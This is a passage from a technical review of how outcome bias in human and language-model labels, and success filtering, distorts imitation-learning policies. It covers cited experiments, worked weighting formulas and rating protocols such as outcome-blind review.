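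The experiment does show that people look beyond the rewards inside a clip, because among pairs with the same difference in partial return, preferences still depended on how much the van's position had improved. Knox and colleagues illustrate this with two clips of a car. In one, the car is speeding toward a wall but hasn't hit it yet, and in the other, it escapes a crash with a scrape. Only the scrape is penalized during the clip, but most people would probably prefer the escape. Raters can therefore still consider the outcome when a clip stops before the ending, because they can imagine what comes next, but they are then judging the risk of a crash rather than its result.

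The two explanations can be distinguished only when chance affects the outcome. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, therefore treat regret and the change in expected return as separate rules. On their example map, a van that enters one tunnel comes out of another at random and may land on a sheep, so the trip with the best result isn't the one with the best decisions. They note that the two rules are identical in the 2022 game.

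Knox and colleagues suspected that people can rank by decisions or by results, and that training and the wording of the question affect which one they use. The later experiments changed the information on the screen, the training and the question, and each kind of change shifted people's preferences toward at least one of these rules. So a ranking doesn't mean the same thing in every project. Two groups of raters who see the same clips may rank them differently because one group judged the driving and the other judged where the van ended up.

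The people who use the rankings can also introduce errors. The partial return rule assumes that raters base their preferences on outcomes, an assumption that *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) questions. If raters instead rank by the quality of the decisions, a training method that uses this rule will misinterpret their labels even when those labels contain no outcome bias.

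To test outcome bias directly, researchers would show labelers the same recorded actions with different endings and compare their labels. None of these robot and preference studies did that. Their results show several ways outcomes can affect a label, but not how much a lucky ending raises a labeler's opinion of the actions before it. The closest measurements, such as the one-point difference in the supervisors' grades, come from other kinds of work.

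### Demonstrators who expect to be judged by results

Outcomes can affect a data set before anyone labels it, because demonstrators who know how others will judge them may change what they do. One possible reason is that people choose what they expect to feel good about once they know the result, as Lewis and Simmons found in nine experiments reported in *Prospective Outcome Bias*.

In one experiment, 403 people imagined spending 10 dollars on ten extra tickets in a raffle with 100 tickets and a prize of 200 dollars. Some imagined that they had started with tickets 1 to 60, and others with tickets 1 to 30. The winning number was 50 for everyone, so the extra tickets made no difference in either case. People still rated the purchase higher when they had won. Lewis and Simmons argue that people foresee this reaction and will therefore pay more to improve chances that are already good. They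 describe it with a weighted average:

```
willingness to pay = (1 - w) x (increase in expected winnings)
                     + w x (expected winnings after the increase)
```

With w at 0.2 and a prize of 10 dollars, a person would pay $2.60 to raise the chance of winning from 80% to 90%, but only $1.20 to raise it from 10% to 20%. Each improvement raises the expected winnings by one dollar. The experiments confirmed the direction of the effect, with people more willing to pay when success was already likely.

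A demonstrator with the same tendency would take extra care over attempts that are going well and put less effort into difficult ones. The data set's recordings of hard situations would then be less careful than its recordings of easy ones. This is an inference, since Lewis and Simmons studied how people expect to feel about their own choices, not how robot operators respond to a success flag.

Paying operators by results can change their behavior even without any bias. Suppose an operator earns a fixed amount for each successful lift. A rim grip takes 8 seconds per attempt and fails 60% of the time, while a handle grip takes 20 seconds and fails 20% of the time. The operator earns more with the rim grip, because it gives three successes a minute and the handle grip gives 2.4. If the operator deletes the failed attempts, the data set will contain only successful rim lifts, each with a correct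 success flag, and nobody will be able to tell from the recordings how often the grip fails.

If the payment doesn't reward speed, or failures are expensive, demonstrators may become too cautious instead. Amin and colleagues report that policies trained on high-quality T-shirt demonstrations were slow but usually succeeded. Operators anxious to avoid failures would produce slow, successful demonstrations, but awkward controls could also have slowed them down. For this task, the team raised the threshold so that only about 10% of the robot's attempts counted as positive, which favors the fastest ones.

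Labelers can also change their labels because of how the labels will be used. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite research by Treiman and colleagues in which people changed their answers when they believed the answers would train an AI system, sometimes overriding their own judgment to teach it a norm. A labeler who wants a robot to be careful might mark down a risky grip that worked, which would reduce the influence of luck on the label. A labeler who cares more that the robot finishes the job might rate the same grip highly, which would increase that influence.

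### Language models as raters

Developers increasingly use language models to judge recorded answers, and these models too could overlook a bad method when the result is correct. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, tested this on math and science questions, each with two correct answers. Another model replaced the reasoning in the better answer with nonsense but kept the final result. Some of the judges were typed decision models, which return a probability for each option instead of writing text. Their probability of preferring the altered answer fell by a median of 0.83, and most of them clearly detected the broken reasoning. But the faults were blatant (one rewritten solution divided a price by a number of unicorn horns), and subtle errors could be much harder to detect. Because both answers were correct, the test also couldn't show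 whether a judge would prefer a lucky correct answer to a wrong one with better reasoning.

*Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (Jhang, 2026) tested for hindsight bias with 90 everyday situations. Models estimated how likely an outcome was, either without knowing what had happened or after learning that it had occurred. When told to set the outcome aside, GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash didn't inflate its probability, and on average they gave slightly lower estimates than without the information. Leaving out that instruction raised the estimates by 3.93 percentage points for Sonnet and by 0.85 for Gemini at its higher reasoning setting. These effects are small, but the test doesn't measure outcome bias, because the models estimated probabilities and didn't grade anyone's decision.

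## What outcome-biased labels do to an imitating policy

In weighted imitation, a label affects the trained policy only through the weight it gives to each recorded action. For a simple policy, we can use these weights to calculate exactly how much a rater's outcome bias, or luck reflected in a success flag, changes the policy's behavior.

### From weights to action probabilities

If the policy can set its probabilities separately in every situation, plain behavioral cloning reproduces the demonstrators' habits. *Understanding Adversarial Imitation Learning in Small Sample Regime* (2022) gives the exact solution, in which an action's probability in a situation is the number of times demonstrators took it there divided by the number of times the situation came up.

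With weights, training looks for the probabilities that maximize a sum over all examples, in which each example contributes its weight times the logarithm of the probability of its action. Within one situation, examples of the same action add together, so only the total weight of each action matters. Imagine moving a sliver of probability from action A to action B. The sum gains in proportion to B's total weight divided by B's probability, and loses in proportion to A's total weight divided by A's probability. At the maximum no such move helps, so this ratio must be the same for every action, and the probabilities must be proportional to the total weights. An action's total weight is its frequency times its average weight:

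```
                             frequency of the action x its average weight
P(action given situation) =  --------------------------------------------
                             sum of the same product over all actions
```

Under a success filter, an action's average weight is its success rate. *Imitating Past Successes can be Very Suboptimal* (Eysenbach, Udatha and colleagues, 2022) derives the same relation for policies that imitate whatever led to a chosen outcome. In the mug example, with success rates of 80% and 40%, this relation again gives the handle grip a two-thirds share.

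The frequency term can cancel a large difference in success rates. Yang, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022), in *Dichotomy of Control*, studied a choice between two actions in which demonstrators seldom pick the better one. If the better action succeeds 90% of the time but makes up 10% of the data, and the other succeeds 10% of the time and makes up 90%, each contributes 9 successes per 100 recordings. A policy trained only on the successes therefore picks each action half the time. Its success rate is 50%, compared with 18% for cloning everything and 90% for always choosing the better action. More recordings of the same kind won't close the gap, because the formula already assumes unlimited data.

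### A bonus for success

In a simple model, a biased rating equals the action's quality plus a fixed bonus if the action succeeds. An action's average rating is then its quality plus the bonus times its success rate, so the more often an action succeeds, the more its average rating exceeds its quality.

Aiyer and colleagues found a gap of 1.36 points in the bypass case, which gives a rough size for the bonus. Suppose demonstrators choose equally often between two equally good actions. One succeeds 92% of the time, and the other succeeds only 50% of the time, but its successes are worth enough more to make up the difference. An unbiased rater would give both the same score, and the policy would choose each half the time. The table shows what happens if raters instead score every success 1.81 and every failure 0.45, the average ratings of the physician's decision.

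| How training uses the rating | Weight after success | Weight after failure | Share of the 92% action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating as the weight | 1.81 | 0.45 | 60% |
| Exponential, temperature 1 | 6.11 | 1.57 | 60% |
| Exponential, temperature 0.5 | 37.3 | 2.46 | 63% |
| Successes only | 1 | 0 | 65% |

Many training methods use exponential weights, which are e (about 2.72) raised to the power of the rating divided by a temperature setting. A lower temperature makes the differences between weights larger. As the temperature approaches zero, failures lose all their influence relative to successes, and the result approaches the success filter's 65%.

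A shift from 50/50 to 60/40 is harmless here because the two actions are equally good, but the same bias matters when the better action fails more often. With exponential weights at temperature 1, the better action would need a quality rating about 0.4 points higher to be chosen equally often. If its true advantage is smaller, the policy will choose the worse action more often.

The calculation assumes that these ratings, which concern a single surgical decision, carry over to demonstrations. It also gives every recording the average rating, but real raters disagree, and exponential weights give the highest ratings great influence. The bypass ratings varied more after a failure, so some failures would still get large weights. If ratings were normally distributed with the spreads that Aiyer and colleagues report, and one random rater scored each recording, the split would be about 55/45.

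### Rare disasters and rare windfalls

A success flag does more damage when failures differ in cost. In this example, demonstrators again choose each action half the time.

| Action | Good result | Bad result | Average result | Share after a success filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risky | Gains 10, 90% of the time | Loses 200 | −11 | 60% |
| Careful | Gains 10, 60% of the time | Loses nothing | +6 | 40% |

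Filtering raises the policy's success rate from 75% to 78% but lowers its average result from −2.5 to −4.2. If the developer lets the new policy collect fresh recordings, filters those and trains again, the policy takes the risky action more often each time. After five rounds it takes that action 88% of the time, and its average result is about −9.

*Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (Russo, 2026) proves that a policy that exactly imitates the successful episodes succeeds at least as often as the policy that produced the data. For a single choice, the relative gain equals the squared ratio of the standard deviation of the actions' success rates to their mean. Here that ratio is 0.15/0.75, or 0.2, so the success rate rises by 4%, from 75% to 78%. The guarantee applies to the success rate and extends to average results only if success tracks them.

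A rater who scores recordings would presumably mark down a loss of 200 more than a harmless failure. This helps only to a limited extent, because a weight can't fall below zero. If a success has a weight of 1 and a disaster a weight of 0, the risky action still averages 0.9. The careful action averages more only if raters give its harmless failures a weight above 0.75, nearly as high as a success.

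Filters that keep only the very best results can make the opposite mistake and favor long shots. Yang and colleagues describe a choice between an action that always returns 10 and one that returns 100 1% of the time and nothing otherwise. A policy that imitates only the episodes with a return of 100 will always take the gamble, even though it returns an average of 1.

Less extreme cutoffs can be useful. Russo imagines 100 options with rewards between 0 and 1. Ninety-nine average 0.5 but mostly pay close to either 0 or 1, and one reliably pays about 0.9. With a cutoff of 0.8, the reliable option passes about 92% of the time and a typical volatile one about 30%, so the filter strongly favors the reliable one. With a cutoff of 0.99, the reliable option passes 1.5% of the time and the volatile one 6%. A developer who keeps raising the cutoff to get better demonstrations will get them at first,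 but will eventually start selecting for luck.

### Few demonstrations of each choice

The calculations so far have used the true success rates. With few recordings, the observed rates can put the actions in the wrong order. For example, an action that succeeds 50% of the time can appear better than one that succeeds 70% of the time.

| Demonstrations of each action | Weaker action ranks higher | Tie | Stronger action ranks higher |
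|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15% | 50% | 35% |
| 10 | 12% | 12% | 76% |
| 50 | 1% | 1% | 98% |

Going from one demonstration to ten mostly breaks ties in favor of the stronger action. The chance of a wrong order hardly falls.

With one demonstration of each action, a success filter keeps only the stronger action in 35% of situations and only the weaker one in 15%. The policy will then always take the action that was kept. If it chooses at random in the remaining half, its average success rate is 62%, compared with 60% for cloning everything. Filtering on a single result therefore still helps slightly on average, but it trains the policy to take the weaker action every time in 15% of situations.

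Hardly any situation repeats exactly in a long robot episode, so the required fifty demonstrations of the same choice are rarely available. A neural network pools evidence from similar situations, which averages out some of the luck. How much it averages out depends on whether the network groups together situations that call for the same action. Keeping only the highest-scoring demonstrations from a large collection makes the problem worse, because the highest scores tend to include the most good luck.

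### One label for a whole episode

A success flag gives every step in an episode the same weight. The policy therefore copies bad steps from successful episodes and loses good steps from failed ones. Likewise, an unsafe step on the way to a correct diagnosis gets full credit.

The weighting formula still holds at each step, where an action's average weight is the share of episodes that succeed after it. Suppose demonstrators make a certain mistake in 10% of recordings but often recover, so 60% of those episodes succeed, compared with 80% of the others. After filtering, the mistake still makes up 7.7% of the examples. The filter discards 22% of the recordings, and in 82% of those the demonstrator took this step correctly. In longer episodes, a typical step has less effect on the ending, so the flag is even less useful for telling good steps from bad.

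Filtering also removes recordings in which something goes wrong. If a mug slips in 20% of episodes, and the lift succeeds 10% of the time after a slip and 90% of the time otherwise, fewer than 3% of the successful recordings contain a slip. The trained policy will still meet slips in 20% of episodes, because they happen by chance even when it copies the demonstrators' actions, and it will have been trained on very few examples of how to recover.

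Slinko, Zavidnyi and colleagues (2026), in *Step Rejection Fine-Tuning*, measured how much useful material failed runs contain. They trained a language model to fix software bugs by imitating 10,000 recorded runs of a stronger system, half of which had passed the final tests. A second model marked each step as harmful or not, without being given the run's outcome. It marked 4.1% of steps as harmful in the successful runs and 7.1% in the failed ones. If successful and failed runs were equally long, keeping only the successful ones would therefore retain many of the harmful steps and discard about half of the productive ones.

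| Training data | Share of test problems solved |
|---|---|
| None of the runs | 7.0% |
| Failed runs only | 28.5% |
| Successful runs only | 30.9% |
| All runs | 28.5% |
| All runs, ignoring harmful steps in failed runs | 32.2% |
| All runs, ignoring harmful steps in every run | 29.4% |

The model learned nearly as much from failed runs alone as from successful ones, so a run's failure is weak evidence about the quality of most of its steps. Filtering out failed runs still beat training on everything. Keeping the failed runs but excluding their harmful steps from the training signal beat filtering by 1.3 points.

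Extending the same treatment to successful runs lowered the score, which is surprising if the steps flagged as harmful really were harmful. The critic's errors are a likely explanation. On 444 steps that Slinko and colleagues labeled by hand, the critic flagged 28% of the harmful ones, and about 40% of the steps it flagged were not harmful. Successful runs contain fewer real mistakes, so a larger share of the flags there may have been false. A poor step label can evidently be worse than a crude episode label, although this result comes from one training run and scores vary somewhat between runs.

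In another setting, step labels helped a great deal within successful episodes. *WebSTAR* (He, Chawla and colleagues, 2025) recorded a system operating websites and kept 13,338 episodes that a model had judged successful. A grading model then scored every step from 0 to 10, using only the task and what had happened up to that point. Training on all steps gave an average score of 29.9 across ten websites. Training only on the steps that scored above 5, which were fewer than half, raised the average to 39.6 and improved performance on every site.

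The two projects defined a bad step differently, so their percentages aren't comparable. Slinko and colleagues excluded only steps that hindered the task, whereas the graders in *WebSTAR* marked a step down whenever a better alternative existed. For example, Slinko and colleagues would keep a clumsy scroll that the *WebSTAR* graders might mark down. But both projects found that success on a task is poor evidence about the quality of individual steps, and both kept the rejected steps as context so the model could still learn what to do after a mistake.

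A cruder remedy is to discard the whole episode if any step looks unjustified. *WebWatcher* (2025) does this to remove correct answers that came from lucky guesses. It first keeps only episodes with the right answer, then uses GPT-4o to check each step for contradictions, invented content and unjustified tool use. This prevents the policy from copying a lucky guess, but it also throws away the sound steps before the guess, and episodes with wrong answers are discarded before the check.

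Whether a learner can recover step quality from episode labels depends on how the steps combine to produce the label. In *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, Ren and Xie (2026) study labels that equal, on average, the sum of hidden rewards for each step. They propose a method that learns a model of those rewards from the episode labels and uses it to improve the policy. But they also prove that if an episode counts as a success only when every step succeeds, the number of episodes a learner needs can double with each additional step. At 20 steps, that is on the order of a million episodes, even when every action has a predictable effect. Many success flags have this all-or-nothing form, although the result is a worst case and real tasks usually have more structure for a learner to exploit.

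### When the bias cancels

The formula compares actions only within a situation, so luck cancels out if it changes all their success rates by the same factor. If wet mugs halve the success rate of both grips, a success filter halves both weights, and the policy still chooses the handle two thirds of the time. Raters may therefore be unfairly harsh about wet mugs without changing how the policy grips them, provided they are equally harsh about both grips.

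When ratings include a bonus for success, whether the bias cancels depends on how training weights the demonstrations. If two actions succeed equally often, the bonus has no effect under exponential weights because it multiplies both actions' weights by the same factor. If training uses the ratings themselves as weights, equally good actions still get equal weight, but better actions get a smaller share than they should. For example, suppose two actions deserve ratings of 2 and 1, and the bonus adds an average of 1 point to each. Their ratings become 3 and 2, and the better action's share of the combined weight falls from 67% to 60%.

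Even when outcome bias cancels out within each situation, it changes how many examples of each situation remain after filtering. For example, a filter keeps fewer recordings of wet mugs than of dry ones. A real model will therefore fit the wet-mug recordings less well, although the imbalance wouldn't matter with unlimited data and a perfectly flexible model.

Cancellation also requires the recordings to include what the demonstrators based their choices on. Suppose half the mugs are wet and the camera doesn't reveal which. The handle grip works on 80% of dry mugs and 40% of wet ones, while the rim grip works on 60% and 20%. Demonstrators can feel the water, and they use the handle for 90% of the wet mugs and the rim for 90% of the dry ones. Recordings with the handle grip then succeed 44% of the time and recordings with the rim grip 56%. If a filter keeps only the successes, the rim grip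 makes up 56% of the training data, although the handle is better for every mug. The policy then succeeds 49% of the time, compared with 50% without the filter. Filtering can therefore favor a worse technique when demonstrators save the better one for harder cases and the recordings don't show which cases are harder. This doesn't contradict Russo's theorem, which assumes the recordings include what the demonstrators based their choices on.

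### When success is the goal

Outcome labels are appropriate when only success matters, all failures are equally bad, and the recordings show the relevant facts. An action's success rate then correctly measures its quality, so a large set of outcome labels would be a better guide than an outcome-blind rater who misjudges which action works.

The gain from filtering depends on how much the actions' success rates differ. In Russo's example, two actions succeed 49.5% and 50.5% of the time. Imitating only the successes raises the overall rate from 50% to 50.005%, just 1% of the improvement from always choosing the better action.

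Cloning only the successful episodes works much better when the recordings vary widely in quality. Omori, Dong and Ross (2025), in *Should We Ever Prefer Decision Transformer for Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, tested this on two simulated robot tasks from Robomimic, using episodes that partly trained policies had produced at several stages of learning. Only 244 of 1,500 episodes succeeded in one task and 716 of 3,900 in the other. Cloning all the episodes gave an average success rate of 45%, while cloning only the successes gave 89%, despite discarding more than four fifths of the data. When most episodes come from policies that haven't yet learned the task, a success is strong evidence that the policy that produced it was competent.

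*When should we prefer Decision Transformers for Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (2023) found a different result with human demonstrations, comparing policies trained on data from Robomimic operators with different skill grades. Cloning the better operators gave an average success rate of 80.2%, compared with 65.1% for the middle group, 59.5% for the worst and 79.6% for all three together. The grades identified better demonstrations, but using only the top group was barely better than using all three, probably because the extra recordings made up for their lower quality. An error in a grade may therefore do little harm when the policy can learn from the rest of the data.

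Some methods reuse failed recordings by relabeling them with the outcome they reached as the goal. If a robot tries to put a mug on a shelf but drops it in the sink, the recording becomes a successful demonstration of putting a mug in the sink. Eysenbach and colleagues show that this can make a policy worse, because it mixes actions demonstrators took to reach a goal with actions they took while pursuing a different one. In their example, with one situation and two tasks, the policy trained on relabeled data earned about 13% less reward than the policies that had produced the data. Reweighting by success improved on the mixture, but not enough to offset the effect of mixing.

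### Imitation in random environments

Much of the experimental evidence comes from the Decision Transformer, a method that became popular in 2021. It trains on both good and bad episodes, with each episode's return as an additional input, and users then specify a high return. Specifying a return amounts to imitating the episodes that achieved it, so the weighting formula applies here too. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes a 2022 proof by Brandfonbrener and colleagues that such methods find the best policy only under strong conditions, including an environment with almost no randomness.

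Early tests hardly revealed the problem because the standard benchmarks were nearly deterministic. *You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) therefore introduced three tasks that involve chance. The simplest is a single choice between a safe action that always pays 1 and two gambles that lose on average. One gamble pays 1 half the time but averages −2.5. In data from a random player, two thirds of the episodes that paid 1 used the safe action and one third used this gamble, as the formula predicts. A policy that imitates those episodes averages −0.17, which is better than cloning the random player, who averages below −0.5, but worse than always choosing the safe action, which averages 1.

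Paster and colleagues compared the Decision Transformer with conservative Q-learning and their own method, ESPER. Conservative Q-learning estimates the value of each action cautiously, while ESPER replaces an episode's return with the average return of similar episodes. The best possible score in each task is 1.

| Task | Decision Transformer | Conservative Q-learning | ESPER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gambling | −0.02 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
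| Connect Four | 0.8 | 0.61 | 0.99 |
| 2048 | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.81 |

In Connect Four, the opponent neglected the rightmost column 20% of the time, and one of the players in the data always dropped its pieces there. Its wins depended on that neglect, but a policy trained on returns can't distinguish those wins from wins by good play. The Decision Transformer's score is uncertain because the paper's text gives its maximum as 0.2, not 0.8. It scores below ESPER at either value, but it beats conservative Q-learning at 0.8 and loses to it at 0.2. In 2048, a sliding puzzle with random new tiles, increasing the data from 5% to 100% of five million steps didn't improve the Decision Transformer, which supports the claim that the error comes from the labels and not from a shortage of recordings.

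Later work showed that the quality of the demonstrations matters as well as the amount of chance. Good demonstrators make few bad moves, so the data contains few that succeed by luck. Yang and colleagues used FrozenLake, a game in which a player crossing ice sometimes slips sideways, and replaced some of the demonstrator's moves with random ones. With 30% random moves, the Decision Transformer performed about as well as a method designed to ignore luck. With 70%, the other method still learned a reasonable policy, but the Decision Transformer did little better than cloning everything.

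The 2023 comparison of Decision Transformers also tested randomness, by disturbing the actions of trained policies in simulated walking and running tasks. With moderate disturbances and good data, the Decision Transformer, plain cloning and conservative Q-learning all declined by similar amounts. With stronger disturbances and poorer data, conservative Q-learning declined less than the other two. Because the training episodes contained none of this added randomness, the experiment measured how well policies cope with disturbed actions and can't show whether lucky labels had misled them.

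Omori and colleagues questioned whether the Decision Transformer was worth using even on tasks where luck plays little part. On the Robomimic tasks, filtered cloning scored 89%, while the Decision Transformer scored 86% with about twice as many parameters and three times the training time. They argue that when the only reward is a success flag, the return input only marks which episodes are good, and a filter can do that with less compute. By the same reasoning, replacing a Decision Transformer with a success filter doesn't remove the problem Paster and colleagues found. In their gambling task, keeping only the episodes with a return of 1 would leave the same mix of safe choices and lucky gambles.

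## Rating protocols that separate process from outcome

People who collect quality labels can limit outcome bias by controlling what a rater knows when giving a score. They have six main ways to do this.

| Protocol | What the rater knows when scoring |
|---|---|
| Instruction to ignore the outcome | The whole episode, including the ending |
| Separate questions about process and result | The same, but with a separate place to record the result |
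| Rating before and after the reveal | Everything but the ending for the first score, and the ending too for the second |
| Side-by-side comparison | Two episodes, usually with both endings |
| Outcome-blind review | Everything except the ending |
| Step-by-step release | Only what was available at each step |

Most experiments on these protocols used medical, ethical or financial judgments, so applying their results to demonstration labels requires some inference.

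### Telling raters to ignore the outcome

The simplest protocol is to ask raters in the instructions to judge the decision and disregard the result. Baron and Hershey reminded their participants to do this, but even those who said that outcomes shouldn't count gave higher ratings after good results. In the auditing experiments, formally attributing the extra hours to skepticism didn't help either.

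Asking raters to think analytically may work better than asking them to ignore the outcome. In *No harm, no foul*, Gino, Moore and Bazerman (2008) report six studies of ethically questionable behavior. People judged the same behavior less ethical and more blameworthy, and punished it more harshly, when it ended badly than when it ended well, even if chance had determined the result. A rational, analytic mindset could override these intuitions.

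Savani and King (2015), in *Perceiving outcomes as determined by external forces*, tried to make people more aware of luck. In one experiment, people who thought of a person's interactions with the environment as events, rather than as actions or choices, showed less outcome bias about a medical decision. In two others, one using a risky decision and the other an ethical judgment, people who had recalled past events showed less outcome bias than people who had recalled actions or choices.

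A labeling guide could borrow this method by asking raters to describe a recording as a series of events ("the mug slipped") before they score it. But this might also lead them to pay less attention to the demonstrator's choices. Suppose ratings differ by four points between good and poor grips and by two points between lucky and unlucky endings. If the exercise halves both gaps, the outcome bias falls to one point, but the recordings keep the same ranking, so luck affects it as much as before. A test of the exercise should therefore vary the decision as well as the ending.

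Raters who have to answer for their judgments may become harsher without becoming fairer. *The Impact of Accountability on Judgments of Ethical Decisions* (Silva and Simões, 2011) reports an experiment with 251 people, some of whom were held accountable for how they reached their judgments. In some conditions, these participants judged dubious decisions more severely than people who were accountable for results or not accountable at all. If a rater becomes equally severe about decisions that turned out well and decisions that turned out badly, the gap between the two sets of ratings stays the same.

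An instruction to ignore outcomes can also do harm when people follow it, as it would have in the negligence cases where Peecher and Piercey found reverse outcome bias. Jhang's test of hindsight bias suggests that language models may follow such instructions more reliably than people do.

### Asking separate questions

A rater who can give only one score has to reflect a bad result, such as a broken mug, in that score. A form with separate questions about the result and the demonstrator's choices lets the rater record the failure without lowering the grade for the choices.

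Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues (2025), in *AGENTREWARDBENCH*, used separate questions for 1,302 recordings of language models operating websites. Six experts answered three yes-or-no questions about the recordings:

1. Did the actions achieve the goal?
2. Did the model take unnecessary actions that could have unintended side effects?
3. Did it repeat a series of actions without making progress?

If a model buys the product the user requested along with several irrelevant ones, the answer to the second question is yes, regardless of the answer to the first.

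When a second expert labeled a subset of the recordings, the two experts agreed about success 89.3% of the time. They counted about 42% of such recordings as successful, so two people guessing at that rate would agree 51% of the time. This gives a kappa of about 0.78, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

Asking separate questions doesn't guarantee a useful answer to each. Lù and colleagues also had language models answer the questions. When GPT-4o mini, a small model, labeled a recording successful, the experts agreed 62% of the time, but when it labeled one as having side effects, they agreed only about 7% of the time. Removing the recordings it flagged for side effects would therefore mostly remove ones in which the experts found none.

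The experts had seen the whole recording before they answered, so the ending could affect their answers about side effects and repetition. An extra click may look harmless in a successful episode and careless in a failed one. The supervisors in Rotterdam wrote almost entirely about process, but their grades still depended on the outcome. Separate questions may help a rater who is reluctant to praise a failure, but they don't reduce hindsight bias, because the rater already knows the ending when judging how risky the choice was.

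Questions about specific steps leave less room for outcome bias. The position paper *Process Evaluation for Agentic Systems* (Gritta, Paul and colleagues, 2026) argues that evaluators should look for behavior such as skipping a critical step or fabricating tool use. A rater can check the recording for a skipped step, and the answer is the same whether the task succeeded or failed. But such questions don't cover a choice between two permitted actions, such as gripping an object by its rim or its handle.

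### Rating before and after the reveal

In one protocol, the rater watches a recording up to the decision, then scores the decision. The software locks that score and plays the ending, and the rater gives a second score. The first score is an outcome-blind rating, and the difference between the two shows how much the rating changed after the rater saw the outcome.

Some change from the first score may be reasonable, and that score is the baseline for judging how much. Without it, nobody could tell an overreaction to a failure from a low opinion the rater already held.

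Scoring a decision before seeing its outcome doesn't protect a second score, given afterward, from outcome bias. Gino and colleagues found that people condemned behavior after learning of a bad result even if they had considered it acceptable beforehand. A developer who collects both scores should therefore train on the first, unless the ending reveals something about the decision that the earlier part of the recording doesn't show.

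Raters may also repeat their first score to look consistent, much as many participants in 1988 repeated an answer they remembered. Two identical scores are therefore weak evidence that a rater is immune to outcome bias. Having one group rate the recording with its ending and another group rate it without is a safer way to measure the bias, although it takes more raters.

### Comparing cases side by side

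Sezer, Zhang and colleagues (2016) found in *Overcoming the outcome bias* that people gave outcomes more weight when they judged two cases together than when they judged them separately. They had expected that comparing the cases would help people notice when a good result came from bad conduct, or the reverse.

Participants evaluated a person with fair intentions whose actions led to an unfavorable outcome, a person with selfish intentions whose actions led to a favorable one, or both. Those who saw only one person gave the outcome less weight than those who saw both. They also paid more attention to intentions when they rewarded or punished the person and when they judged how valuable future dealings with that person would be. In another experiment, people recommended how to allocate funds to investment managers, and those who evaluated the managers separately showed less outcome bias.

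In the last of the five experiments, Sezer and colleagues emphasized the intentions before participants learned the outcomes. This helped people who saw both cases overcome the bias, which suggests that comparing two cases had made it harder to focus on intentions.

Gino, a coauthor, has been accused of using falsified data in other papers, which Gino denies, so it matters who collected the data for this one. On Many Co-Authors, a website where Gino's collaborators describe the origin of the data in their joint papers, the other three authors state that Gino wasn't involved in collecting data for any of the five experiments, and that Sezer and Zhang collected and analyzed all of it. Their statement covers the 2016 paper but not the six studies from 2008.

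The result seems to conflict with the smaller gap among people who rated both versions of the bypass case, but those people judged the same decision twice with only the outcome changed. Participants in Sezer and colleagues' study compared different people with different intentions, so the outcome was one of several differences. Labelers who rank two recordings also usually compare attempts that differ in more than their outcomes. Rankings might therefore be more vulnerable to outcome bias than single scores, although a clumsy grip differs from a selfish intention and nobody in these experiments rated demonstrations. A project that needs rankings could stop both clips before the ending, or play the endings only after the rater has described what each demonstrator was trying to do.

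### Hiding the outcome completely

In an outcome-blind review, the rater never learns the result. Medical researchers have long dealt with a similar problem. Assessors who know which treatment a patient received tend to report a larger effect when the assessment is subjective. In *Reducing bias in open-label trials where blinded outcome assessment is not feasible*, Kahan, Cro and colleagues (2014) give two conditions for preventing this. The assessors must not know the treatment, and the information they receive must not have been influenced by someone else's knowledge of it. A researcher who knows the treatment may overstate or understate parts of an event when summarizing it, and a blinded committee would then be judging a biased description.

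Raters can sometimes infer the outcome of a demonstration even when its ending is hidden. An operator who has just dropped a mug may add the note "grip slightly loose", and a recording that stops early may reveal that the robot failed. Even without such clues, raters will know the outcome if they know that the project sends them only failures.

Kahan and colleagues also describe two trials where blinding wasn't possible. In one, on stomach bleeding, everyone in a hospital knew which treatment its patients received. Doctors often diagnose new bleeding from symptoms, which leaves room for interpretation. The trial counted new bleeding only if an examination inside the body showed blood, so the assessor had much less to interpret. This rule probably missed new bleeding in a few patients too ill for the examination.

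The other trial measured whether patients needed another procedure to drain fluid around the lung. A doctor who knew which treatment the patient had received could order the procedure without a second opinion if an X-ray showed that fluid filled at least a third of the space. Otherwise, a colleague who didn't know the treatment had to agree, and a blinded chief investigator settled any disagreement. Similarly, in a robotics project, a rater who has seen how a recording ends could reject it alone if the gripper clearly missed the handle, but would need an outcome-blind rater to agree if the grip merely looked weak.

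### Case files written by someone who knew the ending

A case file can reveal the outcome without stating it. Zhu, Li and Mao (2026), in *Where Does Hindsight Enter Clinical Agent Benchmarks?*, measured how much this happens in tests of medical AI. These tests often describe a patient in a summary made from hospital notes, written by doctors who already knew the diagnosis. Test builders filter out summaries that name the diagnosis.

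Zhu and colleagues used MIMIC-IV, a database of US hospital records. For 1,053 emergency patients, they compared such summaries with a description based on the patient's earlier medical history and what the hospital recorded on arrival, such as the main complaint and vital signs. Four language models read each version and chose among 50 groups of diagnoses. The table gives the models' average accuracy.

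| What the models read | Original text | Diagnosis terms deleted |
|---|---|---|
| Arrival record and earlier history | 25.4% | 21.4% |
| Summary in the style of the tests | 39.7% | 36.1% |
| History from the discharge notes | 45.3% | 41.7% |

Deleting the diagnosis terms lowered accuracy by about four points for every version, so the advantage of the later texts stayed the same. The remaining clues include symptoms and synonyms that a list of diagnosis names would miss, such as "melena", the black stools caused by internal bleeding. Writing style doesn't explain the difference either. When a model rewrote the arrival records as narratives in the same way as the summaries, accuracy rose by only 1.5 points. The gap also appeared in a second group of 1,091 patients, where the summaries led by 11.1 points.

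Some of this advantage is legitimate. A doctor at the bedside would have asked how the illness began, and the database has no record of that conversation made at the time. The gaps are therefore an upper limit on the effect of hindsight. A patient may have mentioned black stools on arrival, or whoever wrote the notes may have included them because they fit the diagnosis, and a reader can't tell which from the text.

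Masking clues can also create new ones. When Zhu and colleagues replaced diagnosis terms with a placeholder, a simple text classifier became more accurate (52.5%, up from 49.1%), but deleting the terms did not raise its accuracy. Similarly, a black box over the success flag could help a rater guess the result if the box appears only on some recordings.

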